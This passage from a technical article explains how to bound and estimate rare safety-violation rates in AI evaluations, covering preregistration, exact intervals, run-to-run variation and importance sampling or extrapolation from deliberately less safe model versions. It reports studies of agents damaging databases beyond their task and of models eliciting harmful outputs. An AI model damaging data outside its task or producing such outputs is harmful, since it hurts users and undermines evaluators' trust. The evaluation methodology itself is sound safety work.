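For a claim about a training method, the same calculation applies to runs. Ruling out a fault that affects one run in ten takes 29 clean runs with a fixed sample, or 32 with a score that compares a rate of 10% with one of 1%. With the score, the team can check the results at any time.

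Large drug trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who can see the results for each treatment while the trial is running, though the investigators usually cannot. The committee can recommend stopping early if the drug is clearly harmful, clearly effective or very unlikely to succeed, and the trial plan sets statistical limits for these decisions in advance. Most benchmarks run in simulation, where collisions injure no one, so they have little reason to stop early except to save money. Tests with real robots or live payment systems can cause harm. For these, someone outside the team can watch the violation count and halt the test at a preset limit, while the people who tune the methods see no interim results.

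### A plan on one page

For the warehouse robot in the earlier grading table, a plan for comparing two training methods could look like this:

- Constraints: the robot must not touch a person or come within half a metre of one. Code checks both at every step.
- Grades: the four grades in the table, with grades 3 and 4 counted as severe.
- Seeds: 30 training seeds, the same for both methods, and a separate list for the evaluation episodes. A public random number will generate both lists after the plan is online.
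- Checkpoint rule: test the final weights of each run, whatever the earlier checkpoints look like.
- Primary safety outcome: the share of training runs with at least one severe violation in 1,000 evaluation episodes.
- Analysis: report a 95% upper bound for each method, with the training run as the unit. Count diverged runs as faulty, then repeat the analysis without them.
- Stopping rule: stop after 30 runs per method and 1,000 episodes per run. Nobody sees the violation counts until then.

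The team should attach the exact code and settings to the plan and describe its pilot runs. In the template from *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), for example, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried before settling on a design. The team can still change the plan after registration if the final report lists each change and the reason for it.

### Secret runs and public seeds

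The strongest objection to preregistering benchmark experiments is that simulations are cheap and can be run in private. A benchmark team can run the whole experiment over a weekend, keep the version that worked and then preregister it, whereas a drug company can't easily test 1,000 patients in secret. Vaccaro quotes three economists who doubt the value of preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds.

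Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can easily search for a good result. In a simulation, she tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. In her template, researchers disclose their pilot tests and confirm that data collection has not begun. She acknowledges that researchers can lie about both, though a public record makes lying riskier. Carro and colleagues add that outside reviewers can ask for changes to the plan. Even a small change would force a team that had already run the experiment to run it again.

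Public seeds provide better protection because they rely much less on the team's honesty. The team publishes its plan and a cryptographic hash of its code, and names a future random number that nobody can predict or control, such as the result of a national lottery draw. A fixed formula then turns that number into the training and evaluation seeds. The team can't have selected these seeds, even if it secretly ran thousands of others.

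The fingerprint is essential because a seed determines a training run only together with the exact code, so changing an irrelevant setting can turn a bad run into a good one without changing the seed. Outsiders can often check for this in small policies by rerunning training with a few of the listed seeds. Large models may come out differently each time even with the same seed, so the team needs to keep its training logs and final weights for inspection.

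Drawing seeds publicly doesn't stop a team from using secret runs to choose convenient tasks, lenient severity thresholds or a weak rival method. The final figures would then be accurate, but the comparison would be biased. Drawing seeds publicly also doesn't stop a team from registering several plans and publishing only one, although readers can at least find the others in a public register.

Hidden tasks can help with the first problem, and they also work for finished language models, which have no training seeds left to draw. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary programme by the US standards agency NIST that tests models on blind data, starting with image analysis, and provides common metrics and scoring. For a safety benchmark, an independent group could write the scenarios, set the severity thresholds for violations, and withhold both until the developer has submitted its model.

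## Estimating a rare violation rate, and what zero violations shows

A controller that commits a severe violation in one of every 1,000 episodes on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test episodes with no severe violations. Its observed violation rate would then be 0%, which is below the true rate, so the team also needs an upper bound on the true rate. A one-line formula gives this bound for a single finished controller, but the bound for a training method depends mostly on how much future training runs could differ from the ones the team has seen.

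### Why the usual interval fails near zero

The interval in most textbooks, known as the normal or Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n],

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of episodes. It assumes that the observed rate varies around the true one in a bell curve, which is reasonable when violations and clean episodes are both common. With no violations, p̂ is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The documentation of *evalpower*, a software library for repeated tests of AI agents, gives the example of 16 runs without a failure. The normal interval has zero width, while an exact one reaches 20.6%. With one, two or three violations, the normal interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate.

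The controller above has a true violation rate of 0.1%, but in 37% of tests it has no violations. The interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. As a result, an interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time contains it only 63% of the time.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the normal interval's coverage (how often it contains the true rate) is erratic, and that the textbook rules for when to trust it are defective. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage. That figure is an average over all success rates, most of them far from zero, so it doesn't show that the intervals are adequate for rare violations.

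### The exact bound after no violations

If a system has violation rate p and its episodes are independent, the chance of no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a rate is compatible with a clean test if it gives at least a 5% chance of one. The highest such rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p for small p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand put forward this "rule of three" for medical studies in 1983, in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication, provided the series had more than 30 patients.

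| Clean episodes | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 97 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The first row applies to any benchmark that runs each scenario once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) repeated 20 office tasks many times with nine language models and compared the database before and after each run to detect damage, such as deleted records outside the task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the development phase, a single run looked clean 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 damaged the database in five of 32 runs of one task, so a single run would have missed the damage 84% of the time.

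*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's rate, so the new agent could be much worse. With the old agent, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions 78% of the time. Bringing the upper bound below the old agent's 0.15% would require 1,996 patients without a serious reaction.

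Tests of AI systems need similar numbers. Ruling out a violation rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean episodes, and ruling out 0.01% takes 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many episodes, so researchers use methods such as importance sampling for still lower rates.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The same reasoning works when there are some violations. For k violations in n episodes, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have a 5% chance:

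Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. With k = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more violations would be equally unlikely. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% for each limit instead of 5%, which is why *evalpower* reports both 17.1% and 20.6% for 16 clean runs. Statisticians call the result the Clopper-Pearson or exact interval.

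For large n, the one-sided upper bound is about 4.7/n after one violation, 6.3/n after two and 9.2/n after four. Four violations in 10,000 rollouts therefore give an upper bound of 0.09%, far below the 3.0% bound from zero violations in 97 rollouts.

Two shorter intervals are popular. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate, so it doesn't collapse at zero. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, which means that it combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before any data. Its prior favours rates near 0 and 1. These are the one-sided upper bounds from each method:

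| Method | 0 violations in 1,000 | 4 violations in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 0.73% |
| Jeffreys | 0.19% | 0.84% |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.89% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.30% | 0.91% |

Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for an upper bound on severe violations because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate. A controller with a true violation rate of 0.2% has a 14% chance of showing no violations in 1,000 episodes, and the Jeffreys bound would then be 0.19%, which is below the true rate. Wilson and Jeffreys are good choices for estimating an ordinary success rate, and Brown and colleagues recommend either for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be too wide. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, chose Wilson for yes-or-no data after simulating evaluations with fewer than 100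 items.

### What the exact bound assumes

The Clopper-Pearson interval is exact only if the episodes are independent and share one violation rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, met this condition by sampling many responses from one model to one fixed prompt. No response was harmful at a temperature of 0.7, but four were at 1.0, where the model's word choice is more varied. Each interval is valid only for that prompt and the temperature at which the responses were sampled.

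The bound also assumes that the grader detects every violation. If a judge model catches 80% of violations and flags none in 1,000 rollouts, the upper bound of 0.30% applies only to the rate of detected violations. The bound on the rate of all violations is 0.30% ÷ 0.8, or 0.37%, and it is higher if the 80% is uncertain.

The assumption of a single violation rate fails most seriously when a team pools episodes from several training runs and makes a claim about the method.

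### Two bounds from ten clean runs

A team trains ten systems with the same method, tests each in 1,000 episodes, and observes no severe violations. If all 10,000 episodes are independent and have the same violation rate, the upper bound on that rate is 0.03%. If the team makes no assumption about how violation rates differ between runs, the upper bound on the mean rate over future runs is 25.9%.

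Let p be the violation rate of a new training run, and let μ be the mean of p over all runs the method could produce.

1. A run has no violations in m episodes with probability E[(1 − p)ᵐ] ≤ E[1 − p] = 1 − μ, so ten independent runs are all clean with probability at most (1 − μ)¹⁰.
2. If every run is either always safe or never safe, the two sides are equal, so the bound that solves (1 − μ)¹⁰ = 0.05, μ = 25.9%, is the lowest that holds for every possible method.

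With three clean runs, the bound is 63%, and with five it is 45%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean runs. The number of episodes per run does not appear in the formula because, in the worst case, one episode is enough to tell which kind of system a run has produced. Without further assumptions, 1,000 clean episodes per run therefore give the same bound on the mean as one.

Similar bounds exist for runs with violations. A run's observed violation rate always lies between 0 and 1, and some confidence bounds for a mean require only known limits like these. The best known uses Hoeffding's inequality, which for ten runs adds 38.7 percentage points to the observed mean. Methods A and B both have an observed rate of 0.4%, so their upper bound is 39.1%. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, proved a tighter bound, which gives the same 25.9%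 for ten clean runs. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) proposes another, proved only for some kinds of data, which gives about 26% for both A and B. These figures are of little use for judging A or B, because they are high mainly to allow for disastrous runs that neither sample contained.

Such runs do occur. In the robot experiments of Yun and colleagues, some policies trained with two ordinary algorithms were unsafe in all 1,000 test episodes. But a team can often justify a limit on a run's violation rate, which lowers the bound. If no run could have a violation rate above 10%, the bound after ten clean runs falls from 25.9% to 2.6%. The team has to justify the limit with something other than the ten clean runs, such as a mechanical speed limit or a large set of earlier runs.

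A paper can also make a claim about the share of bad runs instead of the mean. A run with a violation rate of 1% or more would almost certainly show a violation in 1,000 episodes, so ten clean runs support the claim that at most 26% of the method's runs have a rate that high. The 1,000 episodes do help here, because with only ten episodes per run, most runs with a 1% rate would show no violations.

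### Between the two bounds

A beta-binomial model lets violation rates differ between runs while assuming a particular pattern. Each run's rate comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The number of violations in the run then follows the binomial distribution. The mean rate is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

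When ρ is 0, every run has the same violation rate, and when ρ is 1, each run violates the constraint either in every episode or in none. The two bounds above correspond to these extremes. For values in between, the bound is the mean violation rate at which ten runs of 1,000 episodes would have a 5% chance of producing no violations.

| Intraclass correlation ρ | Upper bound on the mean violation rate |
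|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.13% |
| 0.037 (the estimate for A) | 0.31% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 25.9% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 gives a bound four times as high as pooling the episodes does. The team cannot tell from the ten clean runs which row to use, because any value of ρ fits ten zeros perfectly if the mean rate is low enough.

Estimates from other experiments can help, but they are often rough. Khurdi fitted beta-binomial models to damage counts and got an intraclass correlation of 0.21 for 100 combinations of model and task. For the 13 development combinations that caused damage, the estimated variance between combinations was negative because they differed less than chance predicts, so the software set it to zero. Khurdi treats this as a failure to detect differences, which is right with so few combinations. Method B would also get an estimate of zero, since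 its counts vary slightly less than chance predicts. Khurdi's correlations describe differences between models and tasks, so a team studying training seeds needs data from repeated training.

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats ρ as unknown too. It puts a prior on the mean and another on the spread, then weights each combination by how well it fits the data. Bowyer and colleagues built such a model for test questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage. The same model can be used with training runs in place of passages. In their simulations, it was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size. However, they drew the simulated data from the model's own priors, which guarantees correct coverage on average. With mismatched priors, coverage was generally at least as good as that of normal intervals, but those have poor coverage when the rate is near zero.

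With these priors, ten runs of 1,000 episodes with no violations give an upper bound of about 14%. The bound is this high because the prior on the spread puts a 63% probability on ρ being above 0.5. Someone with good evidence that the seed hardly affects the violation rate could choose a different prior and report an upper bound of 0.1% from the same data. Neither analysis contains a mistake, so a reader who sees only the final bound cannot tell that the prior produced most of it.

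Winkler and colleagues found the same problem with just one unknown rate. For the 167 patients without a reaction, priors commonly described as uninformative gave 95% upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%. They prefer an openly informative prior. They centred one on the old agent's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, and got an upper limit of 0.11%, a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. This is reasonable if the two drugs are similar, but the low limit comes largely from experience with the old drug. In Browne and Eddings's (2002) comments on the article, Browne replied that investigators unwilling to choose a prior will want the exact confidence limit.

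Winkler and colleagues also warn that using an upper bound is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The estimated chance that she was ill was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using a best estimate of that rate. A benchmark team would make a similar error if it used the upper bound on an old controller's violation rate as the baseline for a new one, because overstating the old rate makes the new controller look better.

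When ten runs have no violations, it is best to report both extreme bounds and a middle one, along with the value of ρ or the prior used to calculate the middle one. Earlier runs of similar methods are the best source for that value.

### The bootstrap and the t-interval

Researchers often use the bootstrap to avoid choosing a statistical model. It resamples the ten runs thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled mean rates as the interval. When none of the ten runs has a violation, no resample has one either, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The t-interval, which is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error across runs, also has zero width in this case.

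This failure is common when faults are rare. If one run in ten is faulty, there is a 35% chance that ten runs include no faulty one, and then both methods give an interval of zero width. The intervals therefore miss the true mean at least 35% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Phan and colleagues note that neither method has guaranteed coverage, even for rates between 0 and 1. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, having found them too narrow in nearly every simulation, and few benchmark studies have close to 100 training runs.

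### Forty violations, two answers

The choice of interval matters much more for method A, where one run had 39 of the 40 violations, than for method B. The table shows two-sided 95% intervals for the mean violation rate.

| Interval | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all episodes pooled | 0.29% to 0.54% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| t-interval over runs | −0.48% to 1.28% | 0.27% to 0.53% |
| Bootstrap over runs | 0% to 1.18% | 0.29% to 0.51% |

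The three intervals for B nearly agree, which fits its design effect of about 1. The pooled interval for A is far too narrow because it treats the 39 violations from one run as 39 separate pieces of evidence about the method.

A's t-interval is wide enough to be a warning, but its lower limit is below zero, which is impossible for a rate. Replacing that limit with zero wouldn't fix the underlying problem. The t-interval assumes that the mean of ten runs is approximately normally distributed, and with one large count and nine tiny ones it isn't. The upper limit of 1.28% is therefore unreliable too. The bootstrap interval stays above zero, but its upper limit depends on how often a resample includes the one bad run, and about 35% of resamples leave it out.

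For A, it is more useful to report the faulty run separately. One of the ten runs had a violation rate above 1%, and the two-sided exact interval for the share of such runs is 0.3% to 44.5%. The faulty system had violations in 39 of 1,000 episodes, with an interval of 2.8% to 5.3%. The team therefore knows a lot about how often the faulty system violates the constraint, but very little about how often the method will produce another such system.

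### A certificate for one policy

In *CORE-RL* (October 2026), GS, Ravi and colleagues apply exact bounds to trained control policies that a buyer can't inspect. A telecoms company, for example, may buy one from a supplier that won't reveal how it works. The company can still run the policy in a simulator, count failures and accept it only if the upper bound on its failure rate is low enough.

An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or its cost exceeds the budget. Counting both prevents a policy from passing by ending episodes early or doing nothing. The experiments used 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting, and a policy passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. The overall confidence level was 90%, and each noise setting used a stricter level to account for the number of settings tested. The table shows the results without added noise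 for policies trained with TRPO-Lagrangian.

| Task | Missed goal | Over budget | Either failure | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 0% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point robot | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

The car shows why the bound matters, since its observed failure rate is below 5% but its upper bound is not. The combined measure is less helpful for rare severe violations. It passes both the ant and the point robot, although all of the ant's failures were missed goals and most of the point robot's were breaches of the cost budget. GS and colleagues also publish the separate rates, which a buyer would need.

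The upper bound also depends heavily on the cost budget. Training used a limit of 25, but the main evaluation allowed 100. For the point robot, the bound averaged 3.3% over nine settings with small adversarial disturbances. It would have averaged 47.5% with a budget of 25.

CORE-RL uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound average cost and reward. Even with 10,000 episodes, the upper bound on the point robot's mean cost is 44.3, compared with an observed mean of 29.3. The lower bound on its mean reward is −278, compared with an observed mean of 21.7. The exact bound on the failure rate is much more informative because it uses the binomial distribution instead of only the range of possible values.

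GS and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of episodes needed. With no failures, 45 episodes rule out a failure rate above 5% at 90% confidence, and 59 do so at 95% confidence. At 90% confidence, one failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes, and two raise it to 105. They suggest adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible, but that needs a sequential method, because checking at 45 episodes and again at 77 would raise the chance of wrongly accepting a policy with a 5% failure rate from 10% to 14.5%.

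Even with 10,000 episodes, the certificate covers only one policy under simulated conditions. The point robot's policy passed with noise in its actions, but moderate sensor noise raised its failure rate to 39%. The researchers trained one policy per algorithm and task, all with seed 0, so the results are very weak evidence about TRPO-Lagrangian as a training method. With only one ant policy tested, and that one passing, up to 95% of policies from other seeds could still fail, at 95% confidence.

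## Estimating rates too low to count directly

The exact bounds in the previous section limit how high a violation rate could be. Measuring the rate takes many more episodes. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 expected violations, so the number of episodes needed is about 100 divided by the rate, or 100,000 at a rate of 0.1% and 10 million at 0.001%. At one minute per episode, 10 million episodes would take one machine 19 years. Several recent methods need far fewer episodes, but each relies on an assumption in place of some of the counting.

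### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations more common during testing and then corrects for it. Instead of drawing test cases from their usual distribution P, the team draws them from a proposal distribution Q that favours dangerous cases. Each case x gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), so the estimate from n cases is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

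Suppose the floor is wet in one of every 1,000 episodes of a warehouse simulation. A robot hits someone in 10% of the wet episodes and in none of the dry ones, so the overall violation rate is 0.01%. A test of 1,000 ordinary episodes would probably show no collisions. If the team makes the floor wet in half of the episodes, each wet episode has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each dry one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. About 50 of the 500 wet episodes end in a collision, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01%. Its standard error is about 14% of the rate, and matching that precision would take about 526,000 ordinary episodes.

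Suppose that people sometimes step out from behind a shelf, and the robot also hits someone in one of every 5,000 dry episodes. The true rate is then 0.03%. But the test has a 90% chance of including no dry collisions, in which case the estimate is still about 0.01%, with the same small standard error. In most of the remaining tests, a single dry collision, weighted by 1.998, raises the estimate to about 0.21%, seven times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repeats, but the team runs the test only once.

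If the team tested only wet floors, even the average would be wrong. Importance sampling is unbiased only if Q gives some probability to every case that could produce a violation under P. Defensive mixing ensures this by drawing a fixed share of the cases from P itself. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. A rare failure can still be missing from the sample if Q does not make it more likely.

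### Learning where failures concentrate

The team in this example already knew that wet floors were dangerous, but the cross-entropy method can find dangerous inputs automatically. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test language models on school maths, not safety, but the statistical problem is the same. The paper turned nine problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. A model failed on a version if most of its answers over several attempts were wrong.

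The method starts by filling every blank at random. In each of ten rounds, it draws a batch of versions, keeps the ones the model fails, and makes their values more likely in the next round. It weights the failures by P/Q to correct for the changes made in earlier rounds. It then mixes the final distribution with the original one and uses the mixture as the proposal for importance sampling.

This works well when failures share a cause. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. On a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a field with an area of 35. The third model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had similar weaknesses.

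The largest reduction was on the fruit problem, where Gemini needed 156 times fewer runs than with direct sampling when using a majority vote over 16 answers. With four answers per vote, the reduction on the same problem was only 1.06-fold. Across the 17 pairs of model and template with results at the largest number of votes, the median reduction was 4.6-fold (with a tenth of the cases drawn from P). Kim and colleagues chose the best sample sizes in hindsight, from those whose intervals had the right coverage when compared with a billion draws from stored answers. A team that can't do enough runs to count directly would not have that check.

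The study excluded nine of the 27 pairs of model and template, four with gpt-oss-20b and five with Gemini, because it found no failures in 100,000 versions and the method needs failures to learn from. The lowest rate it estimated was 0.017%, which is above the 0.001% failure rate required for "five nines" (99.999%) reliability. For the excluded pairs, it gives an exact upper limit of 0.00053% from a million draws. Those draws reuse stored answers, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh tests.

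### Sampling from a less safe model

A language model can also respond differently to the same prompt each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a given prompt leads to a harmful response, using a less safe version of the model as the proposal. They made this version by altering the model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights. They then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

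On harmful requests to five open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. The comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 attempts, so it does not validate estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the estimate of five in a trillion for the model Phi-4.

Small changes to a prompt can also shift the estimated rate by more than any sampling error. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million. An ordinary paraphrase raised it to 19%. A precise rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

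### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Extrapolation measures failures in versions of a model where they are common and follows the trend back to the model of interest. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) found that in small language models, importance sampling was more accurate than one form of extrapolation, though both beat direct sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) got better results from a different extrapolation method. Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a version that no longer refused requests, and measured harmful responses at several points between the two. With the resulting estimates, they needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts to distinguish prompts that led to a harmful response at least once in 100,000 rollouts from prompts that never did, which is an easier task than estimating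 a rate.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduced the labelled measurements to one. They start with a model M and a version N that further training has made less likely to write insecure code. For each possible next token u (a word or part of one), they calculate

d(u) = log p_M(u) − log p_N(u).

Adding multiples of this difference to M gives a family of models:

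log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α d(u) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, setting it to 0 gives M, and higher values usually make the failure more common.

The method first scans unlabelled outputs for a value α* at which failures should be common but not close to universal. It then draws 1,024 rollouts at α* and counts the failures, m. Each failing answer also has a score, which is the rate at which its log probability changes with α:

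score = Σ over its tokens of [d(token) − average d at that point],

where the average is over the tokens that the model at α* could have chosen. The mean score of the failing answers, s, estimates the slope of the log failure rate. The estimated failure rate at any other value β is

P(β) = (m/1,024) × exp[(β − α*) s].

In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed at α* = 4.5. If s were 1.5, the estimate for N would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 0.003%. If s were 1.6, the estimate would be 42% lower. A small error in the slope can therefore change the estimate greatly over such a distance. The formula also assumes that the log rate is linear over that whole distance.

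Reichherzer and colleagues compared the estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, all versions of Qwen3-8B on short coding tasks, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000. They found that 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. The method gives no estimate when more than half of the rollouts at α* fail. The researchers added this rule after collecting the direct counts for one pair of models. Without it, the method would have overestimated that pair's rates by factors of 11 and 71, and 37 of 43 estimates would have been within a factor of three.

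They also applied importance sampling to the same rollouts. The table shows four of the 12 targets that involved writing whole functions, including the two worst extrapolations. The last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Task and version | Direct count | Extrapolation ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate | Failures also seen under amplification |
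|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later version | 21 in 175,104 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File conversion, later version | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, earlier version | 20 in 5,120 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Text patterns, later version | 29 in 150,016 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

The first row is a real case of a proposal that misses a kind of failure. Importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate. Extrapolation did much better there, but its estimate for file conversion was eight times too low. In all eight failures counted directly on that task, the code used the safe way of loading a file and failed the security test only because it didn't catch an error. Training had removed most of the original failures, and amplification seldom produced the kind that remained.

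ALE requires the full next-token probabilities of both models, which must share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Developers can get these probabilities for their own models, and anyone can get them for open models, but an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use the method.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

A deployed model also receives prompts that no test included. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how likely the riskiest of these prompts will be to produce a harmful output. For each test prompt, they calculate the probability p of a particular harmful output, which is informative even if the model never produces that output during testing. They convert p to the score −log(−log p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that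 score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest score among a larger number of prompts.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the harmful output about 1.7% of the time.

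They tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. However, many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

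The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, so these results don't show what happens when users change their behaviour. Even a representative source can give a misleading test set. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested 11 language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all of them.

Their reinforcement learning experiment shows one way this can happen. An agent has to reach a goal in a grid world where about 0.15% of layouts contain many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 layouts includes about three on average. Scores from layouts without traps may reveal little about how the agent behaves around traps. Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the agent further until the forecasts become accurate, which reduced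 the squared error by a factor of 14. This helps a developer, but not an evaluator who has to judge a finished system.

### Time to the first unsafe response

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many responses a prompt will produce before an unsafe one. It borrows from survival analysis, which doctors use when a trial ends with some patients still alive and they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Similarly, a team that stops after 500 safe responses knows only that the first unsafe one would come later.

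For each prompt, one method predicts a lower bound on how many responses it takes to get an unsafe one. It then adjusts these bounds using separate prompts, aiming for 90% of new prompts to produce no unsafe response before their bound. In a test of Llama 3.2 1B on sentences that could lead to toxic completions, the share of prompts that met their bound stayed close to 90% at every sampling budget. If responses are independent, a prompt with a 90% chance of producing no unsafe response in its first 100 has an unsafe rate of about 0.1%. The method also works when responses depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker learns from each failed attempt.

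The 90% is an average over all prompts, so a company that selects the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of those prompts will satisfy their bounds. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the old ones, and it covers only what the classifier labels as unsafe.

### Reporting an extrapolated rate

Indirect estimates can have low variance and still be biased. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined two ways to estimate how often an agent completes a difficult task. One splits the task into milestones, and the other uses help from a human expert. Both had lower variance than direct sampling but tended to underestimate the success rate. If the task is dangerous, an underestimate makes the agent look safer than it is.

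A report that gives an extrapolated rate therefore needs to state the assumption behind it, how well the method matched direct counts elsewhere, and which failures it can't reach. For the payments assistant, with invented figures, this could read:

"We estimate that the assistant releases an unapproved payment in 3 of every 100,000 rollouts. We extrapolated from a less safe version that did so in 12% of rollouts, assuming that the log rate is linear. On eight tasks where we could count violations directly, six estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate, and the worst was too low by a factor of eight. The estimate may miss violations that the less safe version does not commit more often than the assistant. We saw no violations in 30,000 direct rollouts, which gives an upper bound of 0.01%."

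The last sentence matters because the direct bound does not depend on the straight-line extrapolation. Five violations in those 30,000 rollouts would have been strong evidence against that extrapolation.

### Searching for failures

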